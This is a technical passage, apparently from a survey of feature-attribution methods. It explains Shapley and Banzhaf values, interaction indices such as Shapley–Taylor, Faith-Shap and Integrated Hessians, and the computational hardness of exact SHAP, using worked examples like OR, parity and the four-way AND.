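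A shorter argument uses another form of the Shapley value. Imagine that the feature values become known one at a time, in a random order, and that each is credited with the change it makes:

φᵢ = average over all n! orders of [v(Preᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Preᵢ)]

Here Preᵢ is the set of features that come before i. An interaction contribution I(W) enters the prediction when the last member of W becomes known, and that member gets all of it. Each member is equally likely to come last, so on average each gets I(W) / |W|. In the OR example, whichever value comes first gets 1/4 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 1/8. In the parity example, the last of the three relevant values gets 1/2, so each averages 1/6.

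### The four axioms

Shapley showed that his formula is the only rule that meets four conditions. Each has a meaning for explanations:

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) | The scores account for the whole change in the prediction |
| Symmetry | If i and j have the same effect on every coalition that lacks both, their scores are equal | Interchangeable feature values get equal credit |
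| Dummy | If i never changes v, its score is 0 | A value with no effect on v gets no credit |
| Additivity | The scores for v + w are the scores for v plus the scores for w | The scores for the average of two models are the averages of their scores |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko value efficiency partly because it puts scores on a common scale, so users can compare them across instances and models. The table's reading of additivity requires the same removal rule for both models, and it can fail if the rule involves retraining. In their follow-up paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead read additivity as letting local contributions be added up across instances.

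Interaction contributions also show why only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof in Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* uses games in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes every member of some set T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the earnings, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally and get 1/|T| each. Every value function, measured from its baseline, is a sum of such games, each multiplied by I(T). By additivity, each feature therefore gets the sum of I(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain it.

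The symmetry axiom makes the shares equal. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) proves that rules with unequal shares can satisfy linearity (a stronger form of additivity), efficiency and the dummy axiom. The asymmetric Shapley values in the previous section are an example. For exclusive OR, they give the entire interaction to whichever feature comes later in the causal order. Equal shares are a sensible default when a user has no reason to treat the features differently, but causal knowledge may provide one.

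*Beyond Shapley Values* is more sceptical of these axioms and regards only efficiency as clearly important for explaining a model. The axioms govern how a rule summarises v, and no summary can correct a poorly chosen v. The paper supports unequal shares with an example that explains the variance of the model X₁ + X₂ when an unused third feature has correlation ρ with X₁. With conditional averaging, the Shapley value assigns the unused feature ρ²/4 of the variance, or 16% if ρ = 0.8, while proportional shares assign it nothing. But with marginal averaging, the ordinary Shapley value would also assign it nothing, so the example is at least as much about the choice of v as about how to share it.

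### Other single-feature scores from the same v

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to score a feature. Its *pure effect* is v({i}) − v(∅), the change it makes when no other feature is known. Its *full effect* is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the change it makes when all other features are known, which is what EXPLAIN measures. The Shapley value is a *partial effect*, which includes more of each interaction than the pure effect and less than the full effect.

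The *Banzhaf value*, which John Banzhaf introduced to measure voting power, is another partial effect. It averages a feature's effect over all coalitions of the other features and gives each coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all S without i

All four scores are weighted sums of interaction contributions and differ only in the weights. The last column below uses an example from Fumagalli and colleagues, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The features are independent with mean 0 and the instance is (1, 1, 1), so each term of f is one interaction contribution, equal to 1.

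| Score | Weight on I(W) | OR at (1, 1) | Parity, relevant features | Polynomial at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 1 if W = {i}, otherwise 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/\|W\| | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 11/6, 11/6, 4/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(\|W\|−1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 7/4, 7/4, 5/4 |
| Full effect | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Change to explain | | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5 |

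The full effect includes every interaction in full, so in the OR example the interaction of −1/4 cancels each input's own effect of 1/4. In the parity example, the full effect counts the same interaction three times. Only the Shapley values add up to the change in all three columns. If a value function has no interactions, the four scores are the same.

Fumagalli and colleagues show that the scores can disagree on real text. A sentiment model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its Shapley value and full effect were positive. By itself the word suggests a complaint, but here it helps reverse the effect of "bad", so the pure effect would mislead a reader who wanted to know what the word does in this sentence.

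Correlated features can produce an equally large gap under conditional averaging. In another experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a linear model with interaction terms to data with four features, one of which was only noise. When they set the correlations between features to 0.9, all four, including the noise feature, had similarly high pure effects. The full effects were small because any three features already supplied most of the information in the fourth.

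If v contains only single-feature effects and pairwise interactions, the Shapley value is halfway between the pure and full effects, as in the OR example. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a score that is based on these two effects and divides whatever they leave unexplained equally among the features. This score can differ from the Shapley value only when v contains interactions among at least three but fewer than n features.

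### Shapley or Banzhaf

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random". The Banzhaf value fits the same description, with a separate fair coin toss deciding whether each other feature is known. For the Shapley value, the number of known features is instead drawn first, with every number from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then a coalition of that size is drawn at random.

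The difference grows with the number of features. With 20 features, coalitions of 9 or 10 of the other features carry about 35% of the weight in a Banzhaf value, but 10% in a Shapley value. The empty coalition carries 5% of the Shapley weight and about two millionths of the Banzhaf weight. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) notes more generally that the Shapley value emphasises very small and very large coalitions.

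Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, recommend Banzhaf values for models built from decision trees. They find these values easier to interpret than Shapley values because a Banzhaf value is the expected change in the prediction when a feature is added. They also object that the Shapley value depends on orderings, although the order of the features, (man, 40) or (40, man), should not matter to a model. The equal-shares formula weakens this objection because it gives the same scores as the Shapley value without mentioning order. *InstaSHAP* (2025) presents that formula as more intuitive than the one based on orderings, but *Beyond Shapley Values* finds its meaning for model explanations unclear.

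Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) give another interpretation of the Banzhaf value in *Kernel Banzhaf*. They fit an additive formula to v that adds half of a feature's score if the feature is known and subtracts half if it is not. The Banzhaf values are the scores that minimise the total squared error over all 2ⁿ coalitions, so they give the best additive approximation to v when every coalition counts equally.

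Banzhaf values are not efficient. In the parity example, they add up to 3/8, although the prediction rose by 1/2. Karczmarz and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency matters when people use the scores as amounts, for example to explain an insurance premium, but consider it less important for ranking features. Banzhaf and Shapley values often rank features similarly. In three of the four data sets they tested, the 20 features with the highest average absolute scores came in the same order under both methods. One likely reason is that the two methods give the same weights to single effects and pairs, and differ only for interactions among three or more features.

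However, scores that agree on average can still differ for a single prediction. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that for certain models with binary features, including OR, any weighted average of a feature's effects gives the same mean absolute importance if all inputs are equally likely. For OR, that importance is 1/4 for each feature, whether it is calculated from pure effects, Shapley values or full effects. But at (1, 1), each feature has a pure effect of 1/4, a Shapley value of 1/8 and a full effect of 0.

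### What one number per feature hides

Compare OR with the additive model g(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + x₁/4 + x₂/4, again with evenly distributed inputs:

| Input | OR | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3/4 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 3/4 | 3/4 |

At (1, 1), both models predict 1 from a baseline of 3/4. In g, each input contributes its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The OR model gives the same scores, because 1/4 − 1/8 is also 1/8. A user who sees only the explanations can't tell the models apart. But changing the first input to 0 leaves OR at 1 and lowers g to 3/4, so a score of 1/8 doesn't determine how the prediction would respond to that change.

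Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that, in general, the Shapley values for one instance cannot show whether a model uses separate effects or complex interactions. They also point out that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions with different signs. A feature can also score zero when its own effect cancels its share of a single interaction. Suppose a model with two evenly distributed binary inputs gives 0.4 at (1, 1), 0.6 at (0, 1), 0.8 at (1, 0) and 0.2 at (0, 0). At (1, 1), the first input's own effect is +0.1 and the interaction is −0.2, so its score is 0.1 − 0.2/2 = 0. Changing that input to 0 would still raise the prediction from 0.4 to 0.6.

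Comparing a feature's scores across many instances can reveal interactions that the scores for one instance don't show. In g, x₁ = 1 scores 1/8 whatever x₂ is, but in OR it scores 1/8 at (1, 1) and 3/8 at (1, 0). Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, with marginal averaging, the Shapley values of a model without interactions depend only on each feature's own value, even if the features are correlated. When they tested this on such a model with the standard SHAP software, the scores fell almost exactly on the model's own curve for the feature. If a plot of scores against a feature's values shows a wide scatter, the model contains interactions or the scores contain estimation errors.

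Such interactions are common in ordinary classifiers. Bordt and von Luxburg found that, on income data, a random forest relied on interactions among many features at once. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, also had interactions of very high order, although they tended to be less accurate than models with no interactions. Complicated interaction contributions are therefore not a sign that a model has learned more.

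In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) argue that a complete list of interaction contributions is too long to interpret, and that scores for single features can mislead. They propose dividing the features into groups whose members interact strongly and giving each group one score. For OR at (1, 1), such an explanation could assign the whole rise of 1/4 to the two inputs together.

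## Scores for groups of features that act together

For a model with 20 features, a full list of interaction contributions has about a million entries. Shapley values reduce it to 20 numbers, but they don't show which features acted together. An *interaction index* is a compromise that gives a score to every group of features up to a chosen size k, called the order of the explanation. At order 2, 20 features produce 210 scores, one for each feature and each pair, and at order 3 they produce 1,350.

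In *Beyond TreeSHAP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues explained a tree ensemble's prediction for one instance in the California housing data. The Shapley values gave latitude a positive contribution. At order 2, where pairs of features also get scores, most of that contribution moved to the pair of latitude and longitude, so the exact location mattered rather than how far north it was.

An index that scores groups of up to k features must either leave out interactions among more than k features or assign them to smaller groups. The main indices do this differently. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that three of them (n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap) give identical scores when no interaction involves more than k features. Each score is then the group's interaction contribution.

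### The discrete derivative

All these indices start from a measure of how strongly a group interacts in a given context. For a pair, it is the change in one feature's effect when the other becomes known. If T is a coalition that contains neither i nor j, then

δᵢⱼ(T) = [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j})] − [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The first bracket is the effect of i when j is known, and the second is its effect when j is not. For a group S of any size, the same idea gives the *discrete derivative* of v with respect to S at T:

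δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L), over all L ⊆ S

δ_S(T) is the interaction contribution I(S) plus the contribution of every larger group made by adding members of T to S, so it equals I(S) when T is empty.

The sign of the interaction between two features can depend on which other features are known. In a majority vote among three features, let v be 1 if at least two of them are known and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is unknown, δ₁₂(∅) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because both of the first two are needed, and when it is known, δ₁₂({3}) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is enough. An index that gives this pair a single score has to average the two values, and the result depends on the weights.

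### Averages over contexts

The oldest general index is the *Shapley interaction index*. Guillermo Owen studied pairs of players in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the idea to groups of any size in 1999. Writing s and t for the sizes of S and T, the index is

Σ [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · δ_S(T), over all T that contain no member of S

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the weights as a random process. The process fuses the group S into a single player, puts all the players in random order, and evaluates δ_S at the set of players before the fused one. For a group of one, the expected result is the Shapley value.

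Grabisch and Roubens showed that the Shapley interaction index is the only extension of the Shapley value to groups that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a *recursive axiom*. For a pair of features i and j, the recursive axiom sets the score to the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its value when j is always absent.

A useful test case is a four-way AND, where v is 1 when all four features are known and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero interaction contribution is that of the full group, which is 1. If feature j is always present, the other three features form a three-way AND, in which feature i has a Shapley value of 1/3. If j is always absent, i has a Shapley value of 0. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is therefore 1/3 − 0 = 1/3.

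The *Banzhaf interaction index* gives every context the same weight:

Σ δ_S(T) / 2^(n − s), over all T that contain no member of S

Each pair in the four-way AND gets 1/4 because it interacts only when both other features are known, which is one of four possible contexts. Grabisch and Roubens showed that the same axioms lead to this index if single features get their Banzhaf values. The index also satisfies *2-efficiency*, meaning that merging two features into one produces a feature whose score is the sum of theirs. In the four-way AND, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/8. Merging two of them leaves a three-way AND, in which the merged feature's value is 1/4. This property is useful when the division into features is arbitrary, such as when an analyst chooses whether to treat an address as one feature or two.

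*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) places both indices in a broader family whose weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. Every index in the family is also a weighted sum of the interaction contributions of S and all the larger groups that contain it. The contribution of a larger group W has weight 1/(|W| − |S| + 1) in the Shapley interaction index and 1/2^(|W| − |S|) in the Banzhaf version.

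Because of these weights, both indices count a large interaction again for every smaller group inside it, so their scores don't add up to the prediction. In the four-way AND, the Shapley values of the single features already add up to 1, and the six pairs add another 2. For an AND of n features, the pairs' scores total n/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that for majority votes, the total over all groups grows without limit and alternates in sign as features are added, although the prediction never exceeds 1.

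### Making the scores add up

An interaction index is efficient if the scores of all non-empty groups of up to k features add up to v(N) − v(∅). For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies Shapley's four axioms. But *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that many rules satisfy the same axioms once groups can also receive scores. Each of the following indices adds a different requirement that leaves only one rule.

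**n-Shapley values** keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the largest size and correct the scores of smaller groups. (The n in the name is the order, written k here.) At order 2, the correction takes half of every pair's score from each of its two members:

score of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ (Shapley interaction index of {i, j}), over all j ≠ i

In the four-way AND, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4 and belongs to three pairs, each with a score of 1/3, so the feature's own score becomes 1/4 − ½ · 3 · 1/3 = −1/4. The scores of the four features and six pairs add up to 4 · (−1/4) + 6 · 1/3 = 1.

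For order 2, these are the *SHAP interaction values* that Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced for tree models in 2018. Their software prints a square table that splits each pair's score equally between two cells and has the corrected single-feature scores on the diagonal. Each feature's row adds up to its Shapley value. In the example, a row has −1/4 on the diagonal and 1/6 in each of three other cells, for a total of 1/4.

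Bordt and von Luxburg extended the correction to every order. Writing Δ_S for the Shapley interaction index of S, the score of a group S at order k is

Σ B_|K| · Δ_(S ∪ K), over all K outside S with |S| + |K| ≤ k

The coefficients are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that starts 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30. They arise because the total must stay fixed when the order rises. Going from order k − 1 to order k adds a score for each group of size k, so the scores of the smaller groups inside it must together fall by the same amount. The equation for this condition is the one that defines the Bernoulli numbers.

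In the four-way AND, the scores change a good deal from one order to the next:

| Order | Singles | Pairs | Triples | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. The pairs have a positive score at order 2 and a negative one at order 3, although the model and instance are the same. Readers can therefore infer little from a pair's sign alone if the model has interactions among more features than the order of the explanation.

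**Shapley–Taylor** prevents large interactions from affecting small groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an *interaction distribution axiom*: if the model consists of a single interaction among the features in W, then any smaller group inside W gets a score of zero unless it has the maximum size k. Groups smaller than k therefore receive exactly their own interaction contribution, I(S). Groups of size k receive

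(k/n) · Σ δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t), over all T that contain no member of S

where C again counts combinations. In the four-way AND at order 2, the axiom gives every single feature zero. Symmetry makes the six pairs equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each gets 1/6.

The "Taylor" in the Shapley-Taylor interaction index refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and puts everything else in a remainder. In the index, the scores for groups of fewer than k features are the derivatives at the empty coalition, and the groups of size k share the remainder.

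**Faith-Shap** treats the explanation as a formula that should predict v for every coalition, by adding the scores of all the reported groups inside it. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores that minimise the squared error

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − sum of the scores of all groups inside S]², over all S

while requiring an exact match for the empty and the full coalition, which guarantees efficiency. They prove that the four axioms then determine the weights for every other coalition:

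μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

With these same weights, the best formula that uses only single features has their Shapley values as its coefficients. When pairs are included, the best fit to the four-way AND has 3/10 for each pair and −1/5 for each single feature.

Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction score was +0.818, the largest in the sentence. Weighting all coalitions equally gives a related index, Faith-Banzhaf, which is not efficient. For the four-way AND, it predicts 11/16 for the full coalition instead of 1.

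### Why the same AND gets different scores

The pair scores have a common interpretation. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p, independently. In the four-way AND, two features interact only if both of the others are known, so their expected discrete derivative is p². Tsai and colleagues give formulas that express each index's top-level scores as an average of this kind over p. At order 2 the weights are:

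| Index | Weight given to p | Each pair | Each single | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | equal for all p | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | only p = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| n-Shapley | equal for all p | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2(1 − p) | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 6p(1 − p) | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1 |

Shapley–Taylor gives most weight to contexts in which few features are known, where the AND shows no interaction, so its pair score is the lowest. Faith-Shap gives most weight to contexts in which about half the features are known. The recursive axiom leads to equal weights for all context sizes and the highest pair score, so n-Shapley must give single features negative scores to bring the total back to 1.

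For the three efficient indices, dividing each pair's score equally between its members gives each feature its Shapley value of 1/4. This division recovers the Shapley value for every v, because the resulting single-feature scores satisfy Shapley's four axioms. The indices therefore give each feature the same total but differ in how much of it they attribute to pairs.

Adding up the scores inside a coalition shows how well each index describes the model when some features are hidden:

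| Features known | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | 0 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |

No sum of scores for single features and pairs can reproduce the AND. Shapley–Taylor is exact when one feature is known, but it predicts 0.5 when three are known and the true value is 0. Faith-Shap's errors are small throughout, and n-Shapley's are only slightly larger.

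### Which remainder rule to prefer

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the corrected single-feature scores can have the wrong sign. Suppose each of three features adds 1 to the output and all three together add another 12. At order 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair 4, while n-Shapley gives each feature −1 and each pair 6, even though learning any feature's value always raises the output. Faith-Shap gives the same scores as n-Shapley here, so the objection applies to it too. At this order, the two methods differ only if the model has interactions among at least four features.

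Tsai and colleagues use a team of 11 workers to make the opposite complaint about Shapley–Taylor. A worker alone produces nothing. In a larger team, each worker adds 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule that generated the numbers. Shapley–Taylor gives each worker 0, because a worker alone produces nothing, and each pair +0.1, which suggests that they cooperate well. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

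The example favours Faith-Shap, because the output follows a formula of order 2 except when exactly one worker is present, and Faith-Shap fits the best formula of that order. But the example also shows a real weakness of Shapley–Taylor, whose scores for small groups depend only on the outputs when almost all features are hidden. Marginal averaging also relies most on replacement values in those cases.

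For the majority vote among three features, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each feature 0, while n-Shapley and Faith-Shap give each pair 0 and each feature 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard a zero for the pairs as a defect, since no feature can achieve a majority alone. The zero is the correct average of the +1 and −1 found earlier, but it wrongly suggests that the features don't interact. No order-2 score can show both that the interactions average to zero and that they exist.

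Shapley–Taylor suits a user who wants to know what small groups do by themselves, as long as the user reads the score of any group of the maximum size, k, as a mixture of its own effect and the effects of larger groups. Faith-Shap suits a user who wants a short formula that predicts how the model responds when values are missing. If the two give very different scores, the model has interactions among more than k features, and raising k may be more useful than choosing between the methods.

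### Interactions from gradients

Neural networks allow another approach, because their outputs have derivatives with respect to the inputs. *Integrated Gradients* is a single-feature method that moves from a fixed baseline x′ to the instance x in a straight line and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that φᵢ is itself a function with derivatives, so Integrated Gradients can explain it in turn. The result, *Integrated Hessians*, measures how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i:

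Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∬ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

All the Γᵢⱼ, including those with i = j, add up to f(x) − f(x′). Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of feature i, which is what remains of φᵢ after subtracting feature i's interactions with all other features.

Two models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" differently. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, correctly classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative, and its strongest interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions suggest that only DistilBERT had learned how negation works.

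Subset-based and gradient-based interaction scores are built from the same terms. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, with a fixed baseline, I(S) equals the sum of the terms in the model's Taylor series that involve every feature in S and no other features, provided the series represents the model. Integrated Hessians distributes these terms differently. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the only interaction contribution is I({1, 2}) = 1, and all three efficient indices of order 2 assign 1 to the pair. Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 to each of Γ₁₁, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂, so the pair gets only half of the total and each feature gets a "main effect" of 1/4, although neither can change the output alone. For a four-way product, each pair gets 1/8 and each single feature gets 1/16.

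The method therefore doesn't isolate pure interactions, even in a model whose only interactions are between pairs of features. It also needs a differentiable model and, in its basic form, a single baseline, although Janizek and colleagues average over several when no single one is suitable. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), are also a problem because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the interactions, which requires no retraining. The method can handle many features, however. For a network with 500 inputs, they estimated that a sampling approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours on 1,000 instances, so they did not run it to completion.

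### Dividing the features into groups

A list of all pairs may still be too long to read. Bordt and von Luxburg draw one bar per feature. They split each interaction equally among its features and stack the shares on those features' bars, coloured by the size of the group. The bars show how much of a feature's score comes from interactions, but generally not which other features are involved.

iSHAP, the method of Xu and colleagues, puts each feature into exactly one group instead. If v(∅) is set to 0, iSHAP looks for the division into groups G₁, G₂, … that minimises

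[f(x) − Σ v(G)]² + λ · Σ |G|(|G| − 1)/2, over all groups G

iSHAP chooses the grouping with the lowest sum of two terms. The first is the error from treating the groups as independent of one another. The second is a penalty of λ for every pair of features that share a group, since otherwise the best solution would be to put all the features together. For OR at (1, 1), with the baseline of 3/4 subtracted, each input alone has a value of 1/4, and both together also have a value of 1/4. Keeping them apart gives a sum of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the error is (1/4 − 1/2)² = 1/16. Grouping them gives no error but a penalty of λ, so iSHAP groups them if λ is less than 1/16.

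Ten features can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, so iSHAP first narrows the search. For each pair of features, it samples contexts and uses a t-test to check whether the pair's average interaction differs from zero. Features can share a group only if a chain of significant pairs connects them. iSHAP then chooses a division, either by an exact search or by merging groups step by step. Finally, it treats each group as one player and computes the groups' Shapley values.

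Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prediction of high demand for rental bicycles. According to the Shapley values, winter and the humidity raised demand and a moderate temperature lowered it, which seems odd. The full list of interaction contributions had 1,024 entries, 751 of them non-zero. iSHAP found two groups of interacting feature values. One described a dry day that was relatively warm for winter, and the other described a Saturday with little wind.

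These short explanations can leave out interactions. Each feature belongs to only one group, so if temperature interacts separately with the season and the day of the week, iSHAP must either group all three or omit one of the interactions. The error term depends only on the full prediction, so two neglected interactions of +0.2 and −0.2 would cancel and go unnoticed. The test can also miss interactions that average to zero, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In the majority vote among three features, if the test sampled both contexts equally often, every pair's interaction would average zero and iSHAP would keep all three features separate.

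Xu and colleagues report in the published version (2025) that participants in a user study found iSHAP's explanations more interpretable and trustworthy. These ratings don't establish that the participants understood the model better.

### Substitution, gating and reversal

Even an exact interaction score may not show how two features interact. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives an example with two evenly distributed binary inputs. The pair's interaction is −1/4 for OR at (1, 1) and also for AND at (1, 0), where it is 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4. In the OR, the second input makes the first unnecessary because either alone makes the output 1, while in the AND it prevents the first from having any effect.

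Oh distinguishes such cases by comparing three effects for each feature i:

- the standalone effect A, which is the pure effect from the previous section
- the in-context effect B, which is the full effect
- the effect of all the other features, C = v(N \ {i}) − v(∅)

The difference D = B − A measures how much the context changes the feature's effect. Oh's rules first label a feature *inactive* if A and B are both negligible, and *standalone* if D is negligible. If A and B have opposite signs, the feature is *reversed*. If B is larger in magnitude than A, it is *amplified*. The remaining features lose some of their effect in context. They are *redundant* if C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D, which means the other features make up for much of the loss. Otherwise they are *gated*.

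| Model and instance | A | B | C | D | Label of the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Redundant |
| AND at (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Gated |
| AND at (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Amplified |
| 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ at (1, 0.9) | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.6 | −0.6 | Reversed |

In the last row, the two features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first two rows differ only in C. The pair's interaction score and the feature's standalone effect are the same in both.

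Oh tested the labels on models fitted to data from known formulas. Rules based only on a feature's first-order score and its pair score never separated redundant from gated features. The three-effect rules identified 74% of the redundant and 76% of the gated cases. Almost the same rules were slightly more accurate overall when applied to Shapley interaction scores (88–91% against 86–88%). The gain over the two-score rules therefore comes from including the other features' effect, and users of existing indices can add the labels without changing their method.

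On four real data sets, Oh compared pairs of feature values whose SHAP scores had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs had different labels, depending on the data set. In a random forest that predicted medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect by itself. On average, its interaction with the context added $7,198 to that effect among smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or above and subtracted $8,804 among smokers below 30. The first average comes from only seven people, and both averages describe the model, not the causes of medical costs.

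The labels depend on how large an effect must be to count. With Oh's default threshold, a tenth of the output's standard deviation, labels from fitted models matched those from the true formulas in 95% of cases. With a threshold ten times smaller, agreement fell to between 60% and 70%. When one feature nearly copied another, a boosted-tree model mostly used one of them, and the copy was labeled inactive rather than redundant in 72% of instances.

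D also combines all of a feature's interactions into one number. If one partner amplifies a feature's effect by 0.2 and another reduces it by 0.2, D is zero and the feature is labeled "standalone". To find such cases, Oh computes the interaction of each pair while keeping all other features at their values in the instance.

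## The cost of exact computation

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for all 2ⁿ coalitions S, and computing just one of these values can take many runs of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the number of coalitions and the computation for each one separately, and puts the practical limit of direct calculation at about 20 features. With 20 features and marginal averaging over 100 training rows, one explanation takes about 105 million runs.

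Exact computation can be infeasible either because there are too many coalitions S or because a single v(S) takes too much computation. With a fixed baseline, each v(S) takes one run of the model, so only the number of coalitions matters. If v instead averages over every combination of 30 binary features, v(∅) alone has about a billion terms. An exact algorithm for many features has to use some structure in the model or the data to avoid both problems.

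### What a hardness result means

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as deciding whether any input makes a logical formula true. A problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems, such as counting the inputs that make the formula true. Most experts believe that neither kind has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

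These results concern the worst case. If a class of models is computationally hard to explain, then under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm works for every model in the class, but many individual models may still be easy to explain.

### Independent features

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. Computing the average is no harder than computing the Shapley values because, by the efficiency property, subtracting all the Shapley values from f(x) leaves the average output.

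The other direction shows that the number of coalitions is not an obstacle here. Shapley's weights depend only on a coalition's size, so an algorithm doesn't need every v(S). It needs only the sums a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, where aₖ adds up v(S) over all coalitions of k features. To find them, let each feature keep the instance's value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise take a random value. The probability that exactly the features in a given coalition of size k are kept is zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ, so the model's average output E_z satisfies

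(1 + z)ⁿ · E_z = a₀ + a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₙzⁿ

Computing E_z for n + 1 values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine the sums. For the OR model at (1, 1), the left side is (1 + z)² − 1/4 = 3/4 + 2z + z². So a₀ is 3/4, the values of the two single-feature coalitions add up to 2, and the full coalition has value 1, as before. To score feature i, the algorithm computes these sums twice for coalitions of the other features, once with i known and once with i removed.

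Exact scores are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees because the average outputs of these models are easy to compute. Computing exact scores is #P-hard for logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid units and general logical formulas.

Surprisingly, logistic regression belongs to the second group. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that exact computation is hard for it using the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two sets with equal sums. They give each number a binary feature whose weight is a large multiple of the number. The model's output is then close to 1 if the chosen numbers add up to more than half the total, and close to 0 otherwise. Exactly one of the two sets in a division therefore gives an output near 1, unless their sums are equal, in which case neither does. The number of equal divisions can thus be calculated from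 the average output, and counting them is #P-hard.

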